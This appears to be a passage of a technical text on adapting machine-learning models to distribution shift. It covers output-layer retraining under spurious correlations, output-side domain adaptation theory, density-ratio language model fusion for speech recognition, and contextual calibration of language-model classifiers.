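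A duck is a waterbird on any background, so the labelling rule for whole images has not changed. The shift is therefore closer to covariate shift than to posterior drift. But the relation between the background features and the class has changed, and the output layer's weights still reflect the old relation.

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether such a network also learns the features of the bird. They trained one on Waterbirds, and it scored 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%. Another network, trained only on images of birds against their usual backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones. The representation therefore contained the features needed to recognise the birds, but the output layer gave the background too much weight.

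Retraining the output layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group, largely solved the problem. The table compares this with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to perform well on the group where it is least accurate and requires a group label for every training example. "Mean" is the average accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
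|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Output layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

The method also helped with text, though less. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and from 55.6% to 70.1% for detecting toxic comments. Group DRO reached 77.7% and 69.9% on the same two tasks.

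Worst-group accuracy after retraining depends little on the original network's worst-group accuracy. Across eight training settings on Waterbirds, the original accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after retraining it was always between 88.0% and 93.1%. A very poor result in the target domain therefore doesn't mean that the representation is useless.

The sample must be balanced. In a sample with the original proportions, the background alone predicts the class correctly 95% of the time, so training would again favour an output layer that relies on it. With equal groups, the background is right only half the time, and the layer has to use the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues built such a sample by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the resulting weights. Balancing the sample requires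 knowing each example's group as well as its class, and the size of the smallest group limits the size of the sample.

The examples used to fit the output layer should also be ones the network was not trained on. When the researchers reused training images for the output layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% instead of 88.3%. The network had fitted the few blond men in its training data, so their vectors differed from those of other blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% when the researchers left blond men out of the network's training and used them only to fit the output layer. A team with few examples of a rare group may therefore get better results by keeping them for the output layer.

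Balancing lowers mean accuracy by about 4 points, as the table shows. Where 95% of waterbirds appear on water, the background is real evidence, and a layer that ignores it makes more errors. A balanced sample suits a target domain where the correlation has disappeared, or a team that cares most about the worst group. It also contains both classes in equal shares, so the layer's probabilities need prior correction if the classes are not equally common in the target domain.

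### When the representation lacks the necessary information

The same approach can fail completely. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) uses images that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and the task is to name the photograph. In the source data, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 always with a plane. In the target data, the pairing is random. The researchers trained networks on the source images in three ways: a supervised network learned from the labels, auto-encoders learned to reconstruct the image, and self-supervised networks learned to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image. They then fitted an output layer to either source or target examples. The table gives target accuracies; guessing gives 50%.

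| Training of the representation | Output layer fitted to source data | Output layer fitted to target data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Auto-encoders (average of four) | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 51.3% | 86.1% |

All three kinds of network perform equally badly with the source output layer. Retraining that layer shows that two of them had represented the photograph and the supervised one had not, at least not in a form that a linear layer could use. The digit was enough to predict every source label and is much easier to learn than the photograph. Shi and colleagues call the gain from refitting the "linear head bias". Measuring it can help diagnose a deployed model, because a large gain means that the old output layer caused much of the error.

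The correlation in this experiment was perfect, which is rare in real data. In similar experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, supervised networks learned the photograph well if 1% of the training images did not follow the correlation. Networks sometimes kept the information even when the correlation was perfect. On digits whose colour always matched the class, a network scored 0% on its worst group, but a new output layer raised this to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%.

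A representation can also lose useful features when no misleading feature is present. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that nothing in training favours keeping a feature that does not improve source accuracy, even if another task would need it. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then fitted an output layer for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, raised accuracy on the original task from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on the new task from 49.7% to 29.2%. Choosing the network by source accuracy would therefore have picked the one that adapted far worse.

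Their remedy is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting point and join their representations into one long vector. With four networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 75.6% to 78.2%. Accuracy on a collection of plant and animal species, with a new output layer, rose from 37.9% to 46.6%. A single wide network with about as many parameters as the four together reached only 37.3% on the species collection, so the gain did not come from size. Each training run seems to keep a different selection of features, and features redundant in the source domain can matter in the target domain. These tests used new classes and new images, so they are harder than adapting to a changed labelling rule for familiar inputs.

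Retraining may also only partly succeed. Image classifiers often rely on an object's texture, whereas people rely on its shape. When shown images with the outline of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its output layer on images without the usual textures, which raised the share to 34.0%. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

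### Tuning more than the output layer

A team with enough labels can unfreeze some or all of the representation if the frozen one is not good enough. Kirichenko and colleagues found that unfreezing hurts when labels are scarce. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with a new output layer, 83.0% when they also retrained the last block of layers, and 77.8% when they retrained everything. But they started the retrained layers from random values, which discarded what those layers had learned. Tuning all layers from their existing values, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, hurt much less.

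One compromise is to fit the output layer first and then tune the whole network. The order makes sense because a new output layer starts with random weights and makes large errors. If all layers learn at once, these errors also change the representation before the output layer has learned to use it. Lee and colleagues trained the source models for Living-17 and Entity-30 in this order, but they did not compare it with the alternatives.

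They did test a related method that begins with the output layer and gradually unfreezes earlier ones. It reached 84.3% on CIFAR-Flip, 87.8% on Waterbirds and 78.5% on CelebA, slightly below tuning everything at once and further below retraining the output layer alone. When only the output side changes, these results give no reason to tune earlier layers after retraining the output layer. Tuning them should be more useful when the representation lacks something the task needs, but these three tasks do not test that case.

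Most of the networks above are ResNets, image models from 2015. Lee and colleagues also tuned two versions of CLIP, a larger model trained on images and their captions, to classify buildings and land use in satellite images from Africa. They used one labelled image for each of the 62 classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Layers tuned | Smaller CLIP model | Larger CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
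| None | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Output layer | 42.6 | 52.3 |
| Last three blocks | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| All | 29.2 | 52.9 |

Tuning every layer hurt the smaller model, and its results depended heavily on which layers were tuned. The larger model gave almost the same result whichever layers were tuned, as long as they included the later ones. Freezing most of the network may therefore help less as models improve. But the shift here is a change of region with the same class definitions, so the comparison doesn't show how large models respond to a new labelling rule.

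### Very few labels

With two to four labels per class, even fitting the output layer can go wrong, because many different layers classify so few examples perfectly. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, add information from the source data. Their method, MixPro, pairs each source example with a random target example of the same class and computes

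(1 − s) Φ(x_source) + s Φ(x_target)

It then fits the output layer to these mixtures. The weight s controls how much the target data influence the layer. When s is small, the layer keeps the spurious patterns of the source, and when s is large, it fits the noise in the few target examples.

On eight image data sets, MixPro beat the other methods by 4.3% on average with two labels per class and by 3.9% with four. In these tests, the researchers chose s and the other settings using a large labelled target sample, which a team with so few labels wouldn't have. When the researchers chose the settings using only the few available labels, accuracy usually fell by less than 10%, and MixPro still did best.

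To save labels, one of the competing methods, PRO², first uses source data to reduce the representation to a few informative directions. Xue and colleagues prove that this can discard information needed to classify target examples. In their example, the source class depends on directions 1 and 2 of the representation, and the target class depends on directions 2 and 3. Direction 3 is pure noise in the source domain, so PRO² drops it. Half of the target examples carry their class information only in that direction, so no output layer trained on the reduced representation can classify them, although the original representation was adequate.

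MixPro has a similar weakness when the labelling rule changes, because it relies on class names meaning the same thing in both domains. In CIFAR-Flip, it would mix old airplanes with new "airplanes" that are trucks. With s = 0.5, the average mixture would be the same for the labels "airplane" and "truck", and the output layer could not separate them. Class meanings stay the same in all of Xue's data sets, so the reported gains do not apply to such cases.

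A simpler way to avoid overfitting is not to fit any weights. A prototypical network averages the vectors of the labelled examples in each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. This is also an output layer. If μ_c is the average for class c, then

−‖Φ(x) − μ_c‖² = 2μ_c · Φ(x) − ‖μ_c‖² − ‖Φ(x)‖²

The last term is the same for all classes, so the method amounts to a linear layer with weights 2μ_c and constants −‖μ_c‖².

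In September 2026, Karania and Maul's *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* compared this method with more elaborate ones on a frozen vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Their own method, WIPT, passes the new image and the labelled examples through a small additional network before averaging. They trained this network, which has 3.5 million parameters, on ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracies in per cent on tests with five classes, where guessing gives 20%.

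| Target images | Class averages, 1 label per class | WIPT, 1 label per class | Class averages, 5 labels per class | WIPT, 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 93.3 | 93.5 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| Satellite images | 62.1 | 64.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Skin lesions | 28.4 | 28.2 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

With one label per class, WIPT has a clear advantage only on satellite images. With five, plain averages have the highest mean accuracy on all three targets, but the differences are within the variation between training runs. Going from one label to five improves accuracy much more than changing the method does.

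The differences between the targets are larger still. On birds, five labels per class are almost enough for perfect classification, probably because the network's original training data contained many similar photographs. On skin lesions, no method that Karania and Maul tested in this comparison reached 40%. The frozen representation may lack the features that distinguish the lesions, or five examples may be too few to show which features matter. Karania and Maul never unfroze the network, so their experiment cannot separate these two explanations. A team with such a result could add labels while keeping the representation frozen. If accuracy levels off at a low value, and tuning earlier layers on the same labels raises it, the frozen representation probably lacks the necessary features.

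## Adapting from examples of target outputs without their inputs

Retraining an output layer requires target inputs paired with their correct outputs. Sometimes a team has plenty of target outputs but none of the matching inputs. For example, a hospital may have years of typed medical reports but no recordings of doctors dictating them. Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *A Theory of Output-Side Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, named this problem output-side domain adaptation. The learner receives labelled examples from the source domain and unpaired outputs from the target domain, and must predict outputs for new target inputs.

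Galanti and Wolf's first example is a model of house prices that must work in a part of the market where all prices lie in one band. They expect adaptation to work better than discarding the houses outside the band, because those houses still help the model learn how much a street or an extra room adds to the price, but they do not prove this. If houses at a given price look the same as before, this is label shift with a numerical output. Suppose the source model predicts a normal distribution for a house's price, with a mean of 420,000 and a standard deviation of 40,000. If target prices lie between 300,000 and 400,000 and are distributed within that band as before, prior correction lowers the mean to about 375,000.

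The paper's second example is a program that learns to write Java from programming tasks paired with Java solutions. It then receives a large corpus of C# code, without the tasks that the code solves, and has to write C#. The same task now requires a different output, so the program would have to infer from the unpaired code a new rule for mapping tasks to outputs, as well as new output frequencies.

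### The first bound

Galanti and Wolf derive an upper limit on the target error of a model h(x) = g(Φ(x)), where Φ is the representation and g is the output layer. Without target inputs, a team cannot compute target representations directly, so it learns an additional function r that maps an output back to a representation. Given a house price, for example, r returns the features of a house that might cost that much.

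The team then compares these recovered representations with those of the source inputs. The comparison uses the discrepancy distance, which comes from earlier work on changed inputs:

disc(D₁, D₂) = max over c and c′ of |R₁(c, c′) − R₂(c, c′)|

Here c and c′ are any two candidate predictors, and R₁(c, c′) is the average loss between their predictions on data from D₁. The distance is large if two candidates nearly agree on one distribution but disagree strongly on the other. Computing it requires no labels, because it compares the candidates only with each other.

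Suppose each candidate multiplies a single number z by a slope between −1 and 1, and the loss is the absolute difference. The slopes 1 and −1 disagree most, by 2|z|. If |z| averages 0.5 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, the discrepancy is 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. If |z| has the same average in both domains, the discrepancy is zero, even if every z is positive in one domain and negative in the other.

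The bound is

R_T(h, y_T) ≲ R_S(h, h_S) + R_S(h_S, h_T) + R_T(h_T, y_T) + disc(Φ(x_S), r(y_T)) + inv(g) + inv(g_T)

R_S and R_T are average losses over source and target inputs, and y_T is the correct target rule. The functions h_S and h_T are the best source and target predictors that use Φ, and g_T is the output layer of h_T. The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times".

| Term | What it measures | Can the team estimate it? |
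|---|---|---|
| R_S(h, h_S) | Source error, relative to the best source predictor | Yes, from labelled source pairs |
| R_S(h_S, h_T) | Disagreement between the best source and target predictors | No |
| R_T(h_T, y_T) | Target error that remains with the best output layer | No |
| disc(Φ(x_S), r(y_T)) | Distance between source representations and those recovered from target outputs | Yes |
| inv(g) | Error after r turns a target output into a representation and g turns it back | Yes |
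| inv(g_T) | Error after g_T turns a representation into an output and the best available inverse turns it back | No, because g_T is unknown |

The last row combines two terms of the theorem, one for actual target representations and one for recovered ones. The printed theorem averages inv(g) over source outputs, but the proof averages it over target outputs.

The proof relies on two assumptions. The first, universal Lipschitzness, is that neither an output layer nor a recovery function can magnify a difference between two of its inputs by more than a fixed factor. The same factor must hold for every function the learner may choose. Many neural networks meet this condition if their weights stay within fixed limits.

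The second assumption is a relaxed triangle inequality. The loss between two outputs must be at most K times the total loss of going from one to the other through any third output. For the absolute loss, K is 1. The squared loss from 0 to 2 is 4, but the losses from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2, so K must be at least 2. Galanti and Wolf use 3. The sign ≲ omits these constants, so a team cannot calculate a maximum error rate from the bound.

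For house prices, the invertibility terms are small only if the representation has already reduced each home to little more than one number, such as an estimate of its value. A small flat in the city centre and a large house in a suburb may cost the same, so no function can recover a full description of a home from its price. A class label usually contains even less information about a representation with hundreds of entries.

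### An adapter between two kinds of output

In the programming example, h_S writes Java and h_T writes C#. Their outputs never coincide, so the disagreement R_S(h_S, h_T) is large however well the model works. Galanti and Wolf therefore add an adapter, a, which translates target outputs into source outputs. The model becomes

h(x) = a⁻¹(b(Φ(x)))

where b writes a Java program for the task and a⁻¹, the adapter in reverse, translates it into C#. The new bound is

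R_T(h, y_T) ≲ R_S(a∘h, y_S) + R_S(a∘h_T, h_S) + R_S(h_S, y_S) + R_T(h_T, y_T) + disc(a(y_T), y_S)

The term R_S(a∘h, y_S) is the error of the model's Java programs on the source tasks. It does not depend on the adapter, because a cancels a⁻¹, leaving only b(Φ(x)). The terms R_S(h_S, y_S) and R_T(h_T, y_T) are the errors of the best available predictors in the source and target domains.

The discrepancy is therefore the only measurable check on the adapter, and it is small if the C# corpus looks like the Java corpus after translation. Whether each translated program still solves the same task depends on R_S(a∘h_T, h_S), and measuring that requires C# solutions to known tasks. If sorting and searching programs were equally common, an adapter that turned sorting programs into searching programs and vice versa could still have a small discrepancy.

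This theorem also assumes that the adapter and the output layers are invertible, and that there is a limit on how much they and their inverses can magnify differences. Real programming languages meet the invertibility condition only roughly, since several C# programs may correspond to the same Java program.

### A rule and its mirror image

Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in both domains, the source rule is y = x, and the target rule is either y = x or y = −x. The target outputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 under either rule, so no number of unpaired outputs can show which one is correct.

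A team that keeps the source model h(x) = x will find a source error of zero, a discrepancy of zero and perfect recovery of the target outputs. But if the target rule is y = −x, the model's average absolute error is 1, twice the error of always predicting zero. In the first bound, all of this error is in the term R_S(h_S, h_T), the average of |x − (−x)|, which the team cannot measure.

An adapter does not help, because both a(y) = y and a(y) = −y make the target outputs match the source outputs exactly. A wrong choice affects only the term R_S(a∘h_T, h_S), which cannot be measured. Galanti and Wolf acknowledge that both bounds contain an "unmeasurable constant", but they report no experiments and so give no evidence that it is small in practice.

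The same problem arises with classes, as in CIFAR-Flip, where swapping equally common labels leaves their frequencies unchanged. With unequal frequencies, if three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of cases, and the names A, B and C later make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the same cases, the team can match each name to its class by frequency. This works only if the team already knows that nothing but the names has changed.

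### When unpaired data can identify the rule

Later work on this ambiguity usually gives the learner unpaired target inputs as well as outputs. Any ambiguity that remains with both also remains without the inputs. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, explain the ambiguity through functions that rearrange the inputs without changing their distribution. For example, a normal distribution with mean μ stays the same when x is replaced with 2μ − x, which is −x when μ = 0. Under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has such rearrangements, and applying one before the correct rule gives a wrong rule whose outputs have the right distribution.

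If the input is a single number from a continuous range, there is only one continuous and invertible alternative to the correct rule. It reverses the order, so the input that should give the highest output gives the lowest. One labelled pair is enough to choose between the two rules, unless it lies exactly at the median. With two or more features, there can be infinitely many alternatives. For instance, if the inputs fill a disc evenly, any rotation leaves their distribution unchanged.

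Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, propose choosing the simplest rule that matches the outputs, meaning the one a network can compute with the fewest layers. They argue that we can reasonably expect only one such rule. This would explain why methods that train on unpaired data often work, but simplicity does not distinguish y = x from y = −x in the example above, because both are equally simple.

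Another approach assumes that translation preserves some property. For translating photographs of faces into cartoon emoji, Galanti and Wolf consider a fixed face-recognition network whose representation of a face should stay nearly the same after translation. This constraint rules out many wrong pairings if the network represents a person's identity similarly in photographs and cartoons, which unpaired images alone cannot confirm.

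A team can also match outputs separately within known groups. Suppose it knows which target outputs belong to positive inputs and which to negative ones. If the positive inputs have positive outputs, the rule is y = x, and if they have negative outputs, it is y = −x. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) cites a proof that, under suitable conditions, two such groups can be enough to identify the rule. However, this approach needs a group label for every example.

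Shrestha and colleagues replace the group labels with a single labelled pair and an assumption about the rule. Each input feature must affect only some of the output features, in a pattern that makes it possible to tell the input features apart. Their method chooses the invertible rule with the fewest such effects that matches the target distribution and the labelled pair. The proof has three steps:

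1. Choosing the rule with the fewest effects leaves only errors that reorder the input features or transform them one at a time.
2. Matching the distribution leaves only a finite number of these transformations.
3. One randomly chosen labelled pair rules out every remaining error with probability one.

They tested this on translating handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, a task in which methods that only match distributions often change a digit's identity. With one labelled pair, the translation error was 0.20, compared with 0.35 for a method that uses the class label of every image and 0.60 to 0.81 for methods without such information. Translating outlines of shoes into rotated photographs required ten pairs. On single-cell measurements, adding a pair helped only when combined with the assumption about the rule.

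The theorem assumes unlimited data and exact pairs. It also needs an invertible rule between inputs and outputs with equally many features, so it does not cover a house price that depends on ten features. Still, it suggests that in output-side adaptation, a few labelled pairs can resolve an ambiguity that millions of unpaired outputs would leave open.

Sequences offer a different way out, because the position of an output carries information. Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, study when a team can learn to transcribe speech from recordings and unrelated texts. Suppose a language has two letters, and A makes up 80% of first letters but only 30% of second letters. A certain sound makes up 74% of first sounds and 34% of second sounds. If α is the share of As that produce this sound and β is the share of Bs that do, then

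0.8α + 0.2β = 0.74

0.3α + 0.7β = 0.34

and the solution is α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. These are the equations of BBSE with the roles reversed, since the class shares are now known and the link between classes and observations is unknown. With only one position, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

Yang and colleagues give two conditions for this to work. Each letter must produce its sounds in the same way at every position, whatever its neighbours. Also, the pattern of how often a letter appears at each position must not be a combination of the other letters' patterns. If either condition fails and nothing else constrains the model, a wrong model can match all the unpaired data perfectly.

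In audiobook transcripts, the smallest singular value of the matrix of shares was about 0.0003. This is above zero, so the second condition holds, but inverting the matrix could magnify errors more than 3,000-fold. Yang and colleagues tested their error bound only in simulations with three labels and sequences of length three. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) compares the task to deciphering an unknown script and cites a related proof that requires known syllable boundaries.

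### The density-ratio score

Adaptation with target outputs alone has had its clearest practical success in speech recognition, where x is a recording and y is its whole transcript. The hospital with typed reports but no recordings can start from a recogniser trained on other speech. It then treats the problem as label shift, with transcripts as the classes, and assumes that p(x|y) has not changed, which means that people pronounce a given sentence the same way in both domains.

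This assumption rules out the mirror-image problem, where the output 0.5 came from x = 0.5 in the source domain but might come from x = −0.5 in the target domain, because that would be a change in p(x|y). The labelled source pairs already show which inputs go with each output, so the unpaired outputs are needed only to estimate how common each output is in the target domain.

McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, use the prior-correction formula for whole transcripts, so that q(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) q(y)/p(y). Taking logarithms, and leaving out the term that all transcripts share, gives the density-ratio score:

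log p(y|x) − log p(y) + log q(y)

Counting how often every possible sentence occurs is impossible, so McDermott and colleagues train two language models, which assign a probability to any sequence of words. One estimates p(y) from the transcripts of the source recordings, and the other estimates q(y) from target text. The recogniser searches for the transcript with the highest score.

An older method, shallow fusion, adds a multiple of log q(y) but does not subtract log p(y), so its results still reflect how common each sentence was in the source. Suppose a recording could be "weather" or "whether", which sound the same. If "whether" is four times as common in the source text, the recogniser gives "whether" a probability of 80%. In the target text, "weather" is three times as common, so "weather" should get 75%. The density ratio method gives this 75%, because it makes the odds of "weather"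 (1/4) × 4 × 3 = 3. Shallow fusion with a multiple of 1 gives odds of (1/4) × 3 = 0.75, so it still ranks "whether" first.

The same formula applies to machine translation, with a German sentence as x and its English translation as y. The German word "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench, and English text about gardens would raise the score of "bench". The experiments below all concern speech.

### Measured gains

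McDermott and colleagues trained a recogniser on 190,000 hours of speech from YouTube and adapted it to spoken web searches using 21 million search transcripts. Adaptation lowered the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript) from 17.5% to 14.5% with shallow fusion and 12.5% with the density ratio.

They also fine-tuned the recogniser on different amounts of transcribed target speech before adding the language models. The table gives word error rates in per cent. The density ratio results use the same strength for both language models, which works slightly worse than tuning each strength separately.

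| Transcribed target speech | No language model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| 10 hours | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| 100 hours | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 21,000 hours | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Ten hours of transcribed speech reduced the error to 12.5%, the same as all 21 million transcripts alone. Using both reduced it to 10.1%. Text is most useful when recording and transcribing even a few hours of target speech is impractical.

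Besides text, the adaptation also used about eight hours of transcribed target speech, which a team with only text would not have, to choose how strongly to weight the two language models. In theory, both should count at full strength, but on development data this gave an error of 16.3%, compared with 13.1% at half strength and 18.0% without them. McDermott and colleagues call the need for such scaling a clear weakness. Their target text also came from transcribed searches, so it matched the test data better than typed documents might.

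### The recogniser's internal language model

One possible reason for the scaling is that a separate language model estimates p(y) from the source transcripts, whereas the recogniser may have learned somewhat different frequencies. With single labels, label counts and average predictions could likewise give different values of p(y). Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, therefore subtract the recogniser's own estimate of p(y) for each transcript, which is called its internal language model.

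Computing this probability exactly would require averaging the recogniser's predictions over all possible recordings. Meng and colleagues approximate it by setting the acoustic part of the representation to zero and using the resulting prediction. The approximation works if the last layers of the network combine acoustic and linguistic information roughly additively, as *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) also explains. *WhisTLE* (2025) describes a variant for Whisper, a widely used recogniser, that feeds the network silence instead.

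Meng and colleagues trained recognisers on 30,000 hours of speech and tested them on audiobooks from outside the training domain. Their method reduced the word error rate by up to 15.5% relative to shallow fusion. It also consistently outperformed the density ratio method, with 27% to 30% fewer parameters because it needs no separate source language model.

Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022) caution in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* that estimates of the internal language model may be inaccurate. They train one model to represent the difference between the target and internal language models directly, and report better results in most of their tests.

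### Recent results

In newer experiments, target text again helps, but subtracting p(y) helps less. In *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Futami and Kawahara (2026) adapted two recognisers built on large language models, one from Japanese talks on everyday topics to academic talks and the other from English audiobooks to company earnings calls. The table gives character error rates (%) for Japanese and word error rates (%) for English. The last two columns refer to the English system.

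| Method | Japanese | English | Parameters (billions) | Computing time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.9 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.40 s |
| Shallow fusion | 12.8 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.49 s |
| Density ratio | 12.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 0.56 s |
| Rescoring five candidates | 13.3 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 0.41 s |
| Merging | 13.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 0.40 s |

Rescoring uses the target language model only to choose among five finished transcripts. Merging, Futami and Kawahara's own method, adds the parameter changes from training on target text to the recogniser and subtracts those from training on source text. It therefore adds no computation when the recogniser runs, but it loses most of the gain on the earnings calls. The density ratio has the lowest error of the five methods in both languages, but its lead over shallow fusion is only 0.3 and 0.1 points, compared with 2 points in the experiment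 by McDermott and colleagues.

In *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026) adapted a recogniser to medical speech in Hausa, a West African language, using 19,421 sentences from health news as the target text. On 250 recordings, the word error rate fell from 29.56% to 23.55% with shallow fusion and to 23.33% with the density ratio. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

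A language model trained on general Hausa text reduced the error almost as much, to 23.96%. Most of the gain came from adding any Hausa language model, and very little from adapting it to medicine. The recogniser has no component that predicts each word from the words before it, so it probably had only a weak internal language model to subtract. The density ratio also had little room to improve on shallow fusion, because it only chose among 50 transcripts that shallow fusion had produced. The test contained only 25 different sentences, each read by ten speakers, so it could easily miss a small advantage.

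A team can train part of the recogniser on target text instead of adding a language model. In *Residual Expert Routing for Text-Only Domain Adaptation of Factorized Transducer ASR*, Kumar, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) used a recogniser with a separate component that predicts the next piece of text from the preceding text. They started with a system for banking, healthcare and insurance calls and trained this component on text from retail and telecommunications calls. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

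| System | Retail | Telecommunications | Original domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.89 | 20.91 | 12.90 |
| Trained on target text | 16.88 | 16.10 | 13.98 |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 17.16 | 17.07 | 12.89 |
| Variable mixture | 16.86 | 16.57 | 12.91 |

Training on target text lowered the error in the new domains but raised it in the original ones, as expected when p(y) changes to q(y). This matters if one recogniser has to serve both. The variable mixture, which uses a small network to decide how much weight to give the adapted component at each point in a sentence, kept most of the gain in the new domains with almost no loss in the original ones. Training and choosing it required no target recordings, whereas Kumar and colleagues used some to set the fixed mixture.

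Target text can correct a model's estimates of which words are likely, but it contains no information about unfamiliar accents, microphones or background noise. *Enhanced Hybrid Transducer and Attention Encoder Decoder with Text Data* (2025) makes the same distinction and adapts only the part of the network expected to handle language. In *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026), the error rate on insurance calls was 10.11% after adaptation with text and 7.92% after adaptation with recordings, even though the original training data had included similar calls.

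Results in the Hausa experiment also varied by type of medical term. Shallow fusion reduced the share of medicine and treatment terms that were missed from 48.0% to 30.7%, but the share of anatomy terms missed rose slightly, from 56.7% to 57.5%. The recogniser may have confused the sounds of the anatomy terms so badly that the correct word was seldom among the candidates. If so, more medical text would not help, and the team would need recordings of people saying those words.

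## Language models used as classifiers

A speech recogniser's internal language model makes common words more likely whatever the recording contains. General language models have a similar bias when people use them as classifiers. To classify a film review as positive or negative, for example, a team might write a prompt that contains a few labelled reviews, followed by the new review and "Sentiment:". The model gives every possible next word a probability. If "positive" gets 3% and "negative" gets 2%, the team ignores all other words and rescales these two to 60% and 40%.

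The prompt and the model's training text make some answers more likely than others before any review comes in. These initial probabilities act like a source label distribution, although the model has no labelled source domain whose classes the team could count.

### How the prompt favours some answers

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this bias in GPT-3. The model tended to repeat the most common label in the prompt, and also the label of the last few examples. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a version with 2.7 billion parameters classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative, although only half were. Changing only the order of four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

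GPT-3 also tended to predict labels that are common words in ordinary text. In a task with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases usually shifted all the probabilities in the same direction and left the ranking of the reviews mostly unchanged. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive, but raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

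### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues measured the shift without labelled data by replacing the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each answer a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives it on the content-free input.

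Suppose the empty input gives "positive" 0.7, and the review above gives 0.6. The review makes "positive" less likely than no review at all, so its text is evidence for "negative". Dividing and rescaling gives

(0.6/0.7) / (0.6/0.7 + 0.4/0.3) = 0.39

On film reviews with four examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 model improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On news topics with no examples in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%.

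### When the true labels are uneven

Contextual calibration is prior correction with the empty-input probabilities as p(y) and equal class shares as q(y). If 80% of the team's reviews are really positive, the correction should restore that rate:

(0.6 × 0.8/0.7) / (0.6 × 0.8/0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2/0.3) = 0.72

The review is now probably positive, whereas it was probably negative under the assumption of equal shares. The uncorrected probability must exceed 70% for a review to be labelled positive if the classes are equally common, but only 37% if 80% of reviews are positive. A team that forces an even split of answers in the second case will therefore mislabel many positive reviews.

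Both calculations assume that the empty input gives the right p(y). *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) questions this, because "N/A" rarely appears as a review in training text and the model may have a bias about "N/A" itself. It proposes having the model write 100 new reviews from the same prompt and classify them, then averaging the probabilities. On 12 tasks and 12 models, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by up to 27 points over no correction and by up to 9 points over earlier methods.

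The same work tested whether the error is due to label shift. On film reviews, one model's AUC was typically above 0.95 whatever the prompt, while its average F1 score hardly reached 0.8. So the model ranked the reviews well but put the threshold in the wrong place, as expected under label shift. This evidence is incomplete, because a poorly calibrated model can have the same AUC.

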